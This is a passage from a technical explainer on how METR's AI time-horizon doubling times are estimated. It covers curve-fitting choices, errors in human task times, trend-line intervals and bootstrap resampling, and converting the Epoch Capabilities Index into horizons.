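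Unexpected failures on easy tasks flatten the curve as well. A logistic curve can give a strong system a 99.9% chance of success on a very short task. At that probability, a failure adds −ln(0.001), or about 6.9, to the loss, while a pass adds only 0.001. A few such failures can therefore outweigh many passes, and the program fits a shallower curve, which lowers the total loss.

A strictly better record can produce a lower 50% horizon. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now drop more steeply. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The same change made no substantial difference to other systems' 50% horizons, since more of METR's tasks were too hard for them.

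Random errors in the human times have the same flattening effect, even if they are as likely to be too high as too low. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose times METR overestimated. These tasks are easier than their recorded times suggest, so AI systems do surprisingly well on them. As a rough calculation, if the true times were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 10,000, and all had the error that Barry found in estimates, γ would on average be about 1 plus the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true times. In natural logarithms that is 1 + 1.1/7.1, or 1.16, so a true doubling time of 4 months would be measured as about 3.5. METR's errors are smaller than this, because many tasks have several timings and the shortest tasks have very little error.

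Barry also estimated the effect on particular systems, using a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). Because the existing errors in the human times are unknown and can't be removed, he added more random errors of increasing size. He refitted the curves on 200 altered datasets for each size and measured how fast the horizons rose as the errors grew. He then extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons with no error. For systems before Opus 4.5, the errors had made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the estimate by 36%, but this figure is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

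| How the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is calculated | 50% horizon | Progress lost, at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| METR's method after the March 2026 correction | 11 hours 59 minutes | none |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 hours | 1.7 months |
| Same difficulty slope for every AI system | about 8 hours 20 minutes | 2.1 months |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 2.6 months |
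| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 3 months |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.7 months |

All of these alternatives lower the estimated horizon, and because they affect the newest systems most, they also lower the growth rate, though by much less. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. Reaching 12 hours by February 2026 takes 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. With the lowest figure in the table, it takes 6.3 doublings, or one every 5.5 months. So cutting the newest horizon by more than half makes the doubling time 19% longer. The change would be smaller if the doubling time came from a line fitted to all the systems instead of from only the first and last.

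Barry tested each method by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each system's curve to the rest, and comparing the curve's predictions with the system's actual results on the missing family. Giving all AI systems the same difficulty slope gave the best predictions. A slope estimated for one system alone picks up the noise in that system's results, which hurts predictions more than the extra flexibility helps. The shared slope is also less sensitive to errors in the human times. The SIMEX adjustment lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 6% with the shared slope, compared with 36% with METR's method.

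### Letting the curve bend

All these calculations use curves in which each doubling of human time makes a task harder by a similar amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on the 228 tasks in TH1.1 and the results of 26 AI systems. They began with the version that had done best in Barry's comparison, in which every system has the same difficulty slope, and replaced log₂(t) with a flexible function f:

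log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t).

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and it can take any shape that never goes down. If doubling a task's length always makes it harder by the same amount, f is a straight line. It is flat over any range of lengths where tasks are about equally hard. All 26 systems share the same f and differ only in their ability, α. METR had also tried splines, but gave each system its own, and these predicted no better than the simpler curve. Nguyen and Fithian think their spline predicted better because all the systems share it.

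Their second statistical model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A task's difficulty is f(log₂ t) plus one amount for its family and another for the task itself. The model also allows for repeated runs on the same task giving similar results. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Six or eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than the same number of runs on different tasks.

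To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until every group had been left out once. They scored the predictions with four measures of accuracy and three ways of weighting the tasks, which makes 12 comparisons. Both their models scored better than the straight-line version in all 12. Much of the improvement came from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes on METR's chart. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to be certain of.

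f was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task in METR's collection is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 2-minute one. A small gain in ability can move a system's horizon across most of that range, so the horizon's exact position within it means little. The new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals for some of the six systems, but the straight and bent curves almost coincided for the strongest systems.

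The flat part has a very large γ, because human time rises fifteenfold while difficulty for AI barely changes. It inflates estimated growth while the best systems are passing through it. It matters much less over the whole scale, because it covers about four of the more than a dozen doublings of human time.

Their second model also gives each system an ability score, α. When they rescaled these scores and plotted them against release dates, the result was almost identical to METR's chart (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be perfect), and closer to it than their own horizons were. METR calculates the logarithm of a horizon as α/β. With a bent curve, one also has to find the human time at which f equals α/β, and the flat part has its effect in this step. The value of α/β is about the same with either curve, because it depends on a system's results on all the tasks, most of which are outside the flat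 part. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR may have been measuring ability and labelling it in minutes.

The match doesn't test whether METR's doubling time is right. Nguyen and Fithian converted ability to minutes with the formula 2^(u + v × α), choosing the values of u and v that best fitted METR's horizons. Changing u multiplies every horizon by the same factor, as c does, and changing v stretches the scale, as γ does. The ability scores therefore support the shape of METR's trend, including that it is nearly straight on a logarithmic chart, but the doubling time still comes from METR's human times.

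Nguyen and Fithian warn that f may not stay straight, and could become flat or steep again, for tasks longer than those in TH1.1, none of which takes over 30 hours. A flat part would speed up the measured growth of the newest systems and a steep part would slow it down, even if their ability kept improving at the same rate.

### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and Moss argued in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons ignore this. Moss's "typical" horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it would pass 80% of tasks of that length picked at random. Moss preferred the marginal horizon because people want to know how a system will do on whatever task comes up,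 and calculated that it was about a tenth as long as METR's figure.

Suppose an AI system has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, and its log-odds of success on a task of average difficulty fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. It then has an 80% chance of completing an average 65-minute task. Now suppose instead that half the tasks of each length are easier than average by 3 in log-odds, and half are harder by 3. At 65 minutes, the system passes 99% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. Success on the easy tasks can rise by at most 20 percentage points, which is too little to offset the drop on the hard ones. The system now reaches 80% overall only on tasks of about 6 minutes, so the spread in difficulty shortens its 80% horizon about tenfold. Its 50% horizon is still 320 minutes, because at that length it passes 95% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones.

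METR staff agreed that the marginal horizon was the one to aim for, but said their method was already closer to it than to the typical one. METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks, hard and easy together, without first averaging the difficulty of tasks of a given length. Differences in difficulty therefore make the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. If tasks varied as much as in the example, METR's curves would be far shallower than they are. Moss accepted that it had been wrong to say METR calculated the typical horizon, but doubted that a curve fitted this way gives the marginal one either. For the last system in Moss's analysis, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal one about 5 minutes, while METR's horizon was 42 minutes.

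Barry had built a similar statistical model and also calculated the marginal horizon. His 80% horizons for the strongest recent systems were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were a tenth as long as METR's. Barry suggested that the difference comes from tasks whose human times are estimates. If METR records a 10-hour task as taking 2 hours, the task looks like an extraordinarily hard 2-hour task. Moss's model treats this as a real difference in difficulty, while Barry's handles estimated and measured times separately. Moss agreed that this could explain shorter marginal horizons, and said estimating them properly would require a model of the human times.

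Barry's explanation makes the tenfold claim doubtful. His later note is also evidence against it, since most of the alternative curves he tried there lengthened recent 80% horizons, by up to 100%. METR's 80% figures are still less reliable than its 50% ones because, as Kwa explains, a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a system gets better at tasks it passes 20% of the time, the curve flattens and the system's 80% horizon can fall.

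Even if Moss were right about the level of the horizons, the doubling time would stay the same as long as tasks vary in difficulty by a similar amount at every length. Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate. Under that assumption, using marginal instead of typical horizons moves the projected date at which AI systems reach an 80% horizon of one month from February 2029 to October 2030.

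## Fitting the trend line and its margin of error

Once every AI system has a time horizon, METR estimates the doubling time with a second fit, a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons plotted against release date. It uses many systems because an estimate from only two can be far off. Cotra puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. Those figures imply a doubling every two months. But if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, there would have been almost no growth between the two.

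### A line through five systems

Suppose a tester measures five AI systems that came out six months apart. The numbers are invented.

| Release month | Horizon | log₂ of horizon in minutes | Value on the fitted line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 minutes | 3.0 | 3.18 | −0.18 |
| 6 | 28 minutes | 4.8 | 4.59 | +0.21 |
| 12 | 1 hour | 5.9 | 6.00 | −0.10 |
| 18 | 3 hours 28 minutes | 7.7 | 7.41 | +0.29 |
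| 24 | 6 hours 28 minutes | 8.6 | 8.82 | −0.22 |

A linear regression finds the line that makes the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible. If x is the release month and y is the logarithm of the horizon, the slope of that line is

slope = sum of (x − 12)(y − 6.0) / sum of (x − 12)²,

where 12 is the average month and 6.0 is the average logarithm. Here that is 84.6/360, or 0.235 doublings per month. The doubling time T is one over the slope, which is 4.3 months.

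The gaps also provide a margin of error. Their squares add up to 0.219. Dividing by 3 (five systems, minus the two numbers that define a line) and taking the square root gives a typical gap of 0.27 doublings. The standard error of the slope is 0.27/√360, or 0.0142. With so few systems, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. The interval is therefore 0.190 to 0.280 for the slope, and 3.6 to 5.3 months for T.

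The interval for the slope is symmetrical, but the interval for T extends 0.7 months below the estimate and 1.0 months above it, because T is the reciprocal of the slope. Raising a slope from 0.2 to 0.3 shortens the doubling time by 1.7 months, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 lengthens the doubling time by 5 months. As the slope approaches zero, the doubling time grows without limit. A fit to only the last three systems gives a T of 4.4 months, but its interval runs from a doubling time of 1.3 months to no growth.

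Systems at the ends of the line affect its slope most. If the last system's horizon were twice as long, T would be 3.7 months. Doubling the middle system's horizon would raise the whole line slightly and leave T at 4.3. The last system lies below the line, so dropping it shortens T to 3.9 months, while dropping the first lengthens T to 4.5. A trend estimate can therefore change noticeably with each new release, even if the underlying pace is steady.

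### Which AI systems to include

METR fits its trend lines only to frontier systems, those that set a record. Of the 33 AI systems with horizons on TH1, 17 had done so. Small differences can decide which systems count. On TH1, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Claude Opus 4, released a month later, had one of 86. Opus 4 therefore set no record, although the two confidence intervals (48 to 165 minutes and 44 to 144 minutes) almost coincide. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a system is just below the previous best or 10% above it, but the frontier rule excludes the first and includes the second.

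Keeping only record-setters also favours lucky scores, because luck affects every measured horizon and a lucky system is more likely to beat the record. Suppose three companies release equally able systems at about the same time, and luck typically shifts each measured horizon up or down by half a doubling. The system with the highest measured horizon will hold the record, and on average that horizon will be 0.42 doublings too high, a factor of 1.3.

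A constant excess would raise the line without changing its slope. But few companies were competing for the record in 2019 and several were by 2025, so the excess may have grown. If it grew from zero to 0.42 doublings over two years in which true horizons doubled six times, a true doubling time of 4 months would be estimated as 3.7 months. A record set by luck can also exclude from the fit a later system that is really better but scores slightly lower.

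Counting every system within some margin of the record is a compromise between keeping only record-setters and including every release. A system that falls a few minutes short of the record is then still included.

Some record-setters may be missing from METR's chart. METR can't test every release, and it warns that the chart isn't a complete record of the most capable systems. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent systems without a measured time horizon. If one of them would have set a record, the trend line could be fitted to a weaker system released later instead.

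Developers also release close variants of the same system. METR measured two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months apart, with horizons of 18 and 29 minutes. Variants tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so two variants provide less information than two unrelated systems. Suppose the developer of the fifth system in the example releases a near-copy in the same month with the same horizon. If both are counted, T still rounds to 4.3 months, but its interval narrows from 3.6–5.3 to 3.8–5.0, even though the copy adds no real information. One could avoid this by keeping a single variant from each family or giving the whole family the weight of one system.

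### Dates and weights

Kwa and colleagues date each system by its public announcement. Someone interested in what AI companies can do internally might prefer the date the developer first used the system. A constant delay between first use and release would shift the line sideways without changing its slope, but a shrinking delay would make the doubling time T shorter by release date than by first use. If a company waited 8 months to release one system and 2 months to release another two years later, the dates of first use are 30 months apart and the release dates only 24. With six doublings in between, T is 5 months by first use and 4 by release. When Kwa and colleagues used estimated training dates instead of release dates, their results were largely the same.

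OpenAI had withdrawn two of the early systems, the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested later versions that OpenAI described as equivalent and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If the later versions were better, these early horizons are too high for those dates and growth looks slower than it was.

An ordinary regression gives every system equal weight, even though some horizons are much less certain than others. A weighted regression gives the less certain ones less influence. If the last horizon in the example is twice as uncertain as the rest, the usual rule gives it a quarter of the weight that each of the others gets, and T becomes 4.1 months. But the newest systems often have the least certain horizons, so weighting can reduce the effect of the most recent progress on the line. Kwa and colleagues found that weighting made little difference to their trend, which covers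 about a dozen doublings.

### How METR resamples its tasks

The interval in the five-system example comes from the scatter around the line. METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which treats the existing tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks METR could have used. The program works in four steps:

1. It draws task families at random until it has as many as in the original suite. Because it can draw the same family more than once, some appear twice and others not at all.
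2. Within each of those families, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. Within each of those tasks, it draws from the AI systems' runs.
4. It refits the success curves and the trend line, and records the doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 166 to 240 days, around their estimate of 207. Similar tasks tend to be passed or failed together, so drawing tasks one at a time, instead of drawing whole families first, would make the suite seem more varied than it is and the interval too narrow.

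The error on the rate depends on both the size of the errors on single horizons and how correlated they are. The AI systems are tested on the same tasks, so their horizons tend to be too high or too low together. Kwa puts the usual error on a single horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. If the five horizons in the example had independent errors of that size, T could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.5 months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the range would narrow to 4.0 to 4.6 months.

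METR's errors probably have less in common than that. Kwa and colleagues measured how much better or worse each system did on a task than the task's length would predict, and found an average correlation of 0.38 between systems. If the errors in the horizons have a similar correlation, the range in the example is 3.6 to 5.2 months, only slightly narrower than with independent errors. This fits Kwa's later remark that error bars for comparisons between systems are "a bit smaller" than those for single systems.

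The length of the trend therefore probably reduces uncertainty about the long-run rate more than the shared tasks do. Kwa says it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, which is a sixfold difference, or 2.6 doublings. Calculated from just GPT-2 and o3, the doubling time would be 5.4 months with the shorter horizon and 6.7 months with the longer one. That difference isn't trivial, but a sixfold error at one end of a two-year trend would make the estimate useless.

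METR's intervals aren't always lopsided in the direction the reciprocal would suggest. For TH1 data from 2023 onwards, the interval of 129 to 211 days extends further above the estimate of 165 than below it, as expected. For the full period, the interval is 162 to 223 days around an estimate of 196, so it extends further below. One likely reason is that TH1 had so few long tasks that the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon extends much further above its estimate than below. Draws that greatly overestimate the horizons of the newest models make the line steeper and the doubling time shorter.

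The bootstrap varies the tasks and runs but keeps the same AI systems, so it doesn't show how the estimate would change if companies had released different ones. Kwa and colleagues did resample the AI systems in a separate check on their forecast. The interval in the five-system example does reflect differences between systems, but it misses any error they all share, because a shared error doesn't add to the scatter.

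Another approach is to fit the success curves and the trend together. METR's two-step method discards information about how certain each horizon is, because its regression treats the horizons as exact. Moss's reanalysis of TH1.1, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated everything at once and put the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. METR's estimate for TH1.1 since 2023 is also 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.5 to 5.3. Moss considers the 3.7 to 5.1 range too narrow, because the analysis treated the human times as exact. METR's bootstrap also treats them as exact, though the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler suggests that this matters little for the rate.

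### Why a high R² is weak evidence

Charts of exponential growth often come with an R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. In the five-system example, R² is 0.99, yet the doubling time could be anything from 3.6 to 5.3 months. When a quantity rises a lot, the rise itself makes up most of the variation, so almost any upward line accounts for most of that variation.

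Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96 for their trend. Across a dozen doublings, systems can still miss a line with that fit by roughly 0.7 doublings, or a factor of 1.6. One of the systems, o3, is so far above the line that a gap this large would occur by chance only about 6 times in 1,000.

A high R² doesn't show that the rate was constant. Suppose horizons double every 6.7 months for a year and then every 3.3 months for the next year. With measurements every six months, the base-2 logarithms of the horizons are 3.0, 3.9, 4.8, 6.6 and 8.4. A straight line through them has an R² of 0.97 and a doubling time of 4.4 months, which is wrong for both years.

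### Where the line starts

The choice of start date can change the estimate more than any choice about dates or weights. In his January 2026 note, Kwa says that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since METR's original paper, a doubling every 3.5 months. He puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. The two figures are compatible because they cover different periods.

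A shorter window gives an estimate that is more relevant to the current pace but much less precise. If companies release systems at a steady rate, halving the window leaves half as many systems, spread over half the time, so the standard error of the slope becomes 2√2, or about 2.8, times as large.

Kwa and colleagues ran into this problem early. Their first data covered nine systems from 2023 and 2024 and gave a doubling time of about six months. Restricting the data to 2024 gave about three months. Adding the very short tasks extended the trend back to 2019 and gave 207 days. Without those tasks, and using only systems from 2023 to 2025, they got 172 days, a difference within the margin of error. They had little confidence in the trend since 2024 because it was based on only seven frontier systems.

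Estimates for a single year vary even more. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. For 2024, Kwa and colleagues had estimated about three months from their early data and 143 days from the fuller set. The longest of these three estimates for 2024 is about twice the shortest.

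The bootstrap interval also doesn't account for how the analyst picked the start date. An analyst might notice that growth seems to pick up in 2024 and start the line there. The fitted rate will then be faster even if the change was only chance, because the analyst chose the window for its fast growth.

The start date also determines which task lengths the line covers. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on TH1.1. A line starting that year therefore crosses most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may come from crossing that range.

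### New tasks and new windows

METR's estimates have fallen from about seven months to less than four, but both the tasks and the window have changed.

| Task suite | AI systems released | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, revised paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 |
| TH1 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| TH1.1, with TH1 horizons before 2023 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | not given |
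| TH1 | from 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
| TH1.1 | from 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| TH1 | from 2024 | 109 days | not given |
| TH1.1 | from 2024 | 89 days | not given |
| TH1.1 and TH2 | to November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | not given |

The estimated doubling time depends on both the time window and the task suite. On TH1, starting the window in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 109, which means 80% more doublings per year. Keeping the 2024 start but replacing TH1 with TH1.1 shortens it from 109 days to 89, or 23% more doublings per year. When the changes are made in this order, the window accounts for about three-quarters of the total change and the tasks for the rest.

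Changing the tasks first gives a different split. Over the full period, the doubling time is 196 days with either suite, so the tasks seem to have no effect and the window seems to account for the whole difference. The two fits match partly because METR didn't retest the three systems from before 2023 and used their TH1 horizons in both. The systems whose horizons fell most were versions of GPT-4, which have little influence on the slope of the full-period line because they are near its middle. They have much more influence on a line starting in 2023, because they are at its beginning.

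The choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time, as a comparison of two systems shows. On TH1, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. On the newer suite, TH1.1, their horizons were 3.6 and 214 minutes. The two systems came out 21 months apart, so the doubling time between them is 5.2 months on TH1 and 3.6 months on TH1.1.

For the window from 2023, METR notes that the TH1.1 estimate of 131 days is within the TH1 interval, though barely, as the interval starts at 129 days. The interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but most TH1.1 tasks also appear in TH1, so a shift this large is more surprising than the interval suggests. This supports METR's view that the added tasks come from a somewhat different range of difficulty. The comparison is imperfect because METR also tested fewer systems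 on TH1.1 and changed its evaluation software.

Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, compared with 89 days for TH1.1 since 2024. The longer doubling time doesn't show that growth slowed, because the newer estimate uses a second suite and includes another year of releases. Running the same AI systems on both suites would help separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new systems, as it did for TH1 and TH1.1. But this would work only for systems with horizons below about 16 hours, because TH1.1 can't measure longer ones reliably.

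## Doubling times from indices that combine many benchmarks

METR can measure an AI system's time horizon only by running it on METR's own tasks, and long tasks are expensive to write and time. A capability index is cheaper because it uses existing benchmark scores. It combines them into one ability score per AI system, even when the systems have no benchmarks in common. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), calculated from 41 benchmarks by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method.

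### Linking easy benchmarks to hard ones

The method resembles item response theory, except that it treats each benchmark as one question with a score between 0% and 100%. Each AI system has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

which means that the log-odds of the score are s × (C − D). The steepness determines how quickly scores rise as ability grows. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The two are equally difficult, but a system has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

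In this invented example, only one of three systems has taken both benchmarks.

| AI system | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 4 |

We can set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. Old's score of 50% then means an ability of 0, and Middle's 88%, or log-odds of 2, means an ability of 2. Suppose the hard benchmark also has a steepness of 1. Middle's 27% is log-odds of −1, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3. New's 73% is log-odds of 1, so its ability is 4. Old and New are therefore 4 units apart, although they have no benchmark in common.

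That distance depends on the steepness of the hard benchmark, which can't be estimated from one shared system. If the steepness is 2, Middle is only half a unit below the benchmark's difficulty and New is half a unit above it. New's ability is then 3 instead of 4, so the progress from Old to New is a quarter smaller. Testing New on the easy benchmark would help, but an ability of 4 predicts a score of 98% there and an ability of 3 predicts 95%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

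Real data contain many more overlaps. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs, and left out systems with three scores or fewer. Their program fits an ability for each system and a difficulty and steepness for each benchmark, so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty on large values. It doesn't use release dates, so the roughly steady rise in ability they found isn't built into the method.

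The choice of benchmarks still affects the result. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any system's answers. A single ability score also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude systems tend to do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests the ability to work out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini systems tend to show the opposite pattern.

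### Points per year

Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves C − D the same, so the predicted scores don't change. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every steepness by 10 also leaves the predicted scores the same. The scores therefore can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so the modeller has to choose both.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its steepness to 1. Epoch AI's public index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The table converts the paper's results to that scale, using the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

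| | Paper's scale | Public scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 |
| GPT-5 compared with GPT-4 | 66% higher | 20% higher |
| Growth of the best systems per year | 0.55 | 13 |
| Time for GPT-5's score to double at that rate | 4.8 years | 11.5 years |

Both columns describe the same systems and the same benchmark results, so neither doubling time measures anything about AI. Temperature in degrees Celsius has the same limitation, because 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, these temperatures are 68° and 50°.

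The ratio of two gaps doesn't depend on where a scale puts its zero or on the size of its unit. On either scale, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is about five times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An index can therefore support a claim that progress was twice as fast in one year as in another, if a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a claim of this kind from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used Anthropic's own index, AECI. METR also has an index, MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues include in their November 2026 update.

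Epoch AI regards its scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index.

### Converting points to hours

To get a doubling time, Ho and colleagues converted index points to METR's time horizons. They took the AI systems that had both an ability score and a horizon, fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. The result was

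horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The best systems gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. In one year the horizon therefore grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, and the doubling time is

T = 12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 4.1 months.

Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of about 5 months in their main text and about 4 months in a footnote that shows this calculation. The interval for the yearly gain corresponds to a doubling time between 3.4 and 5.0 months. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 points on the public scale were worth about one doubling of the horizon when the index launched, which gives 4.6 months.

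The arbitrary unit doesn't affect this result, because if every ability were ten times larger, the yearly gain would be ten times larger and the 3.69 would be ten times smaller. But the 3.69 comes from METR's horizons, so any error that stretches METR's scale also affects it. If METR's human times had the γ of 1.2 from the earlier example, the 3.69 would be 1.2 times too large and the true doubling time would be 4.9 months. The index-based figure is close to METR's own 4.3 months, but only partly confirms it independently. The index adds separate evidence, from more systems and subjects, on how steadily AI systems improve, but the number of points in a doubling still comes from METR's data.

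The conversion also assumes that each additional unit of ability multiplies the horizon by 40, whichever company built the system. Applying the formula to the paper's ability scores shows where this assumption fails.

| AI system | Ability | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon on TH1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 minutes | 18 minutes |
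| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The formula's estimates are within about a third of METR's figures for the three OpenAI systems, but only roughly half of METR's figures for the Anthropic systems. Some of the gap may come from different settings for how long a system could reason before answering, but it also fits the finding that Claude systems are better at programming than their overall ability suggests.

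Such a constant gap wouldn't affect the growth rate among one company's systems. It matters if the record passes from OpenAI to Anthropic, because METR's trend line then includes about one doubling that the index doesn't. If there were six doublings in two years, a seventh would shorten the doubling time from 4 months to 3.4.

Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Most single benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that shared enough systems with METR's data. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less well than guessing the average would. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten systems.

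The remaining scatter adds uncertainty that the 3.4-to-5.0-month range leaves out. An ordinary regression treats the ability scores as exact, and errors in them make the fitted line too shallow. If all the scatter came from such errors, the slope should be about 4.3 instead of 3.69, and the doubling time would be 3.5 months.

Ho and colleagues also extended the trend to October 2028, when they projected an ability of about 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. A 17-week horizon is at least eight doublings beyond GPT-5's, and the data don't show that the relationship between ability and log horizon stays linear that far. An error of 0.1 in the projected ability would change the horizon by about 45%.

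### Lewis's argument that capability has no good axis

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of these measures can show how fast AI capability itself is growing. A score has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to reflect what people care about. Both steps usually preserve rankings, but not necessarily ratios. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

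The distances between AI systems in the index depend on the logistic curve. This curve treats a rise in score from 27% to 50% as roughly the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%, because each adds about one unit of log-odds. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores just as well but would space the systems differently. Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters little for the overall picture. He is more worried that the index uses the same curve for every benchmark, only shifted and stretched. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the scores would determine the order of the systems but not the distances between them.

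The curve's shape matters most near 0% and 100%. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, announced a version of the index that estimates a range of plausible abilities for each system. This version can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so it replaces 100% with 99.9%. The log-odds are 6.9 for 99.9% and 4.6 for 99%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that difference alone equals 11 points, or ten months of progress at 13 points a year. A system's other scores would dilute the effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of replacement value does affect the index.

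Time horizons have a natural zero and unit, but Lewis doubts that they are proportional to capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential growth in horizons. The index and METR's chart would show the same trend on different vertical scales, as the conversion formula also implies.

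The argument works against the claim that AI becomes twice as capable every four months, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that the time humans need for the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months.

### Two measures can share a distortion

The index and METR's horizons both show faster progress since about 2024. Lewis argues that the same measurement problem could have produced both speed-ups, because each measure joins older, easier tests to newer ones that distinguish more sharply between AI systems.

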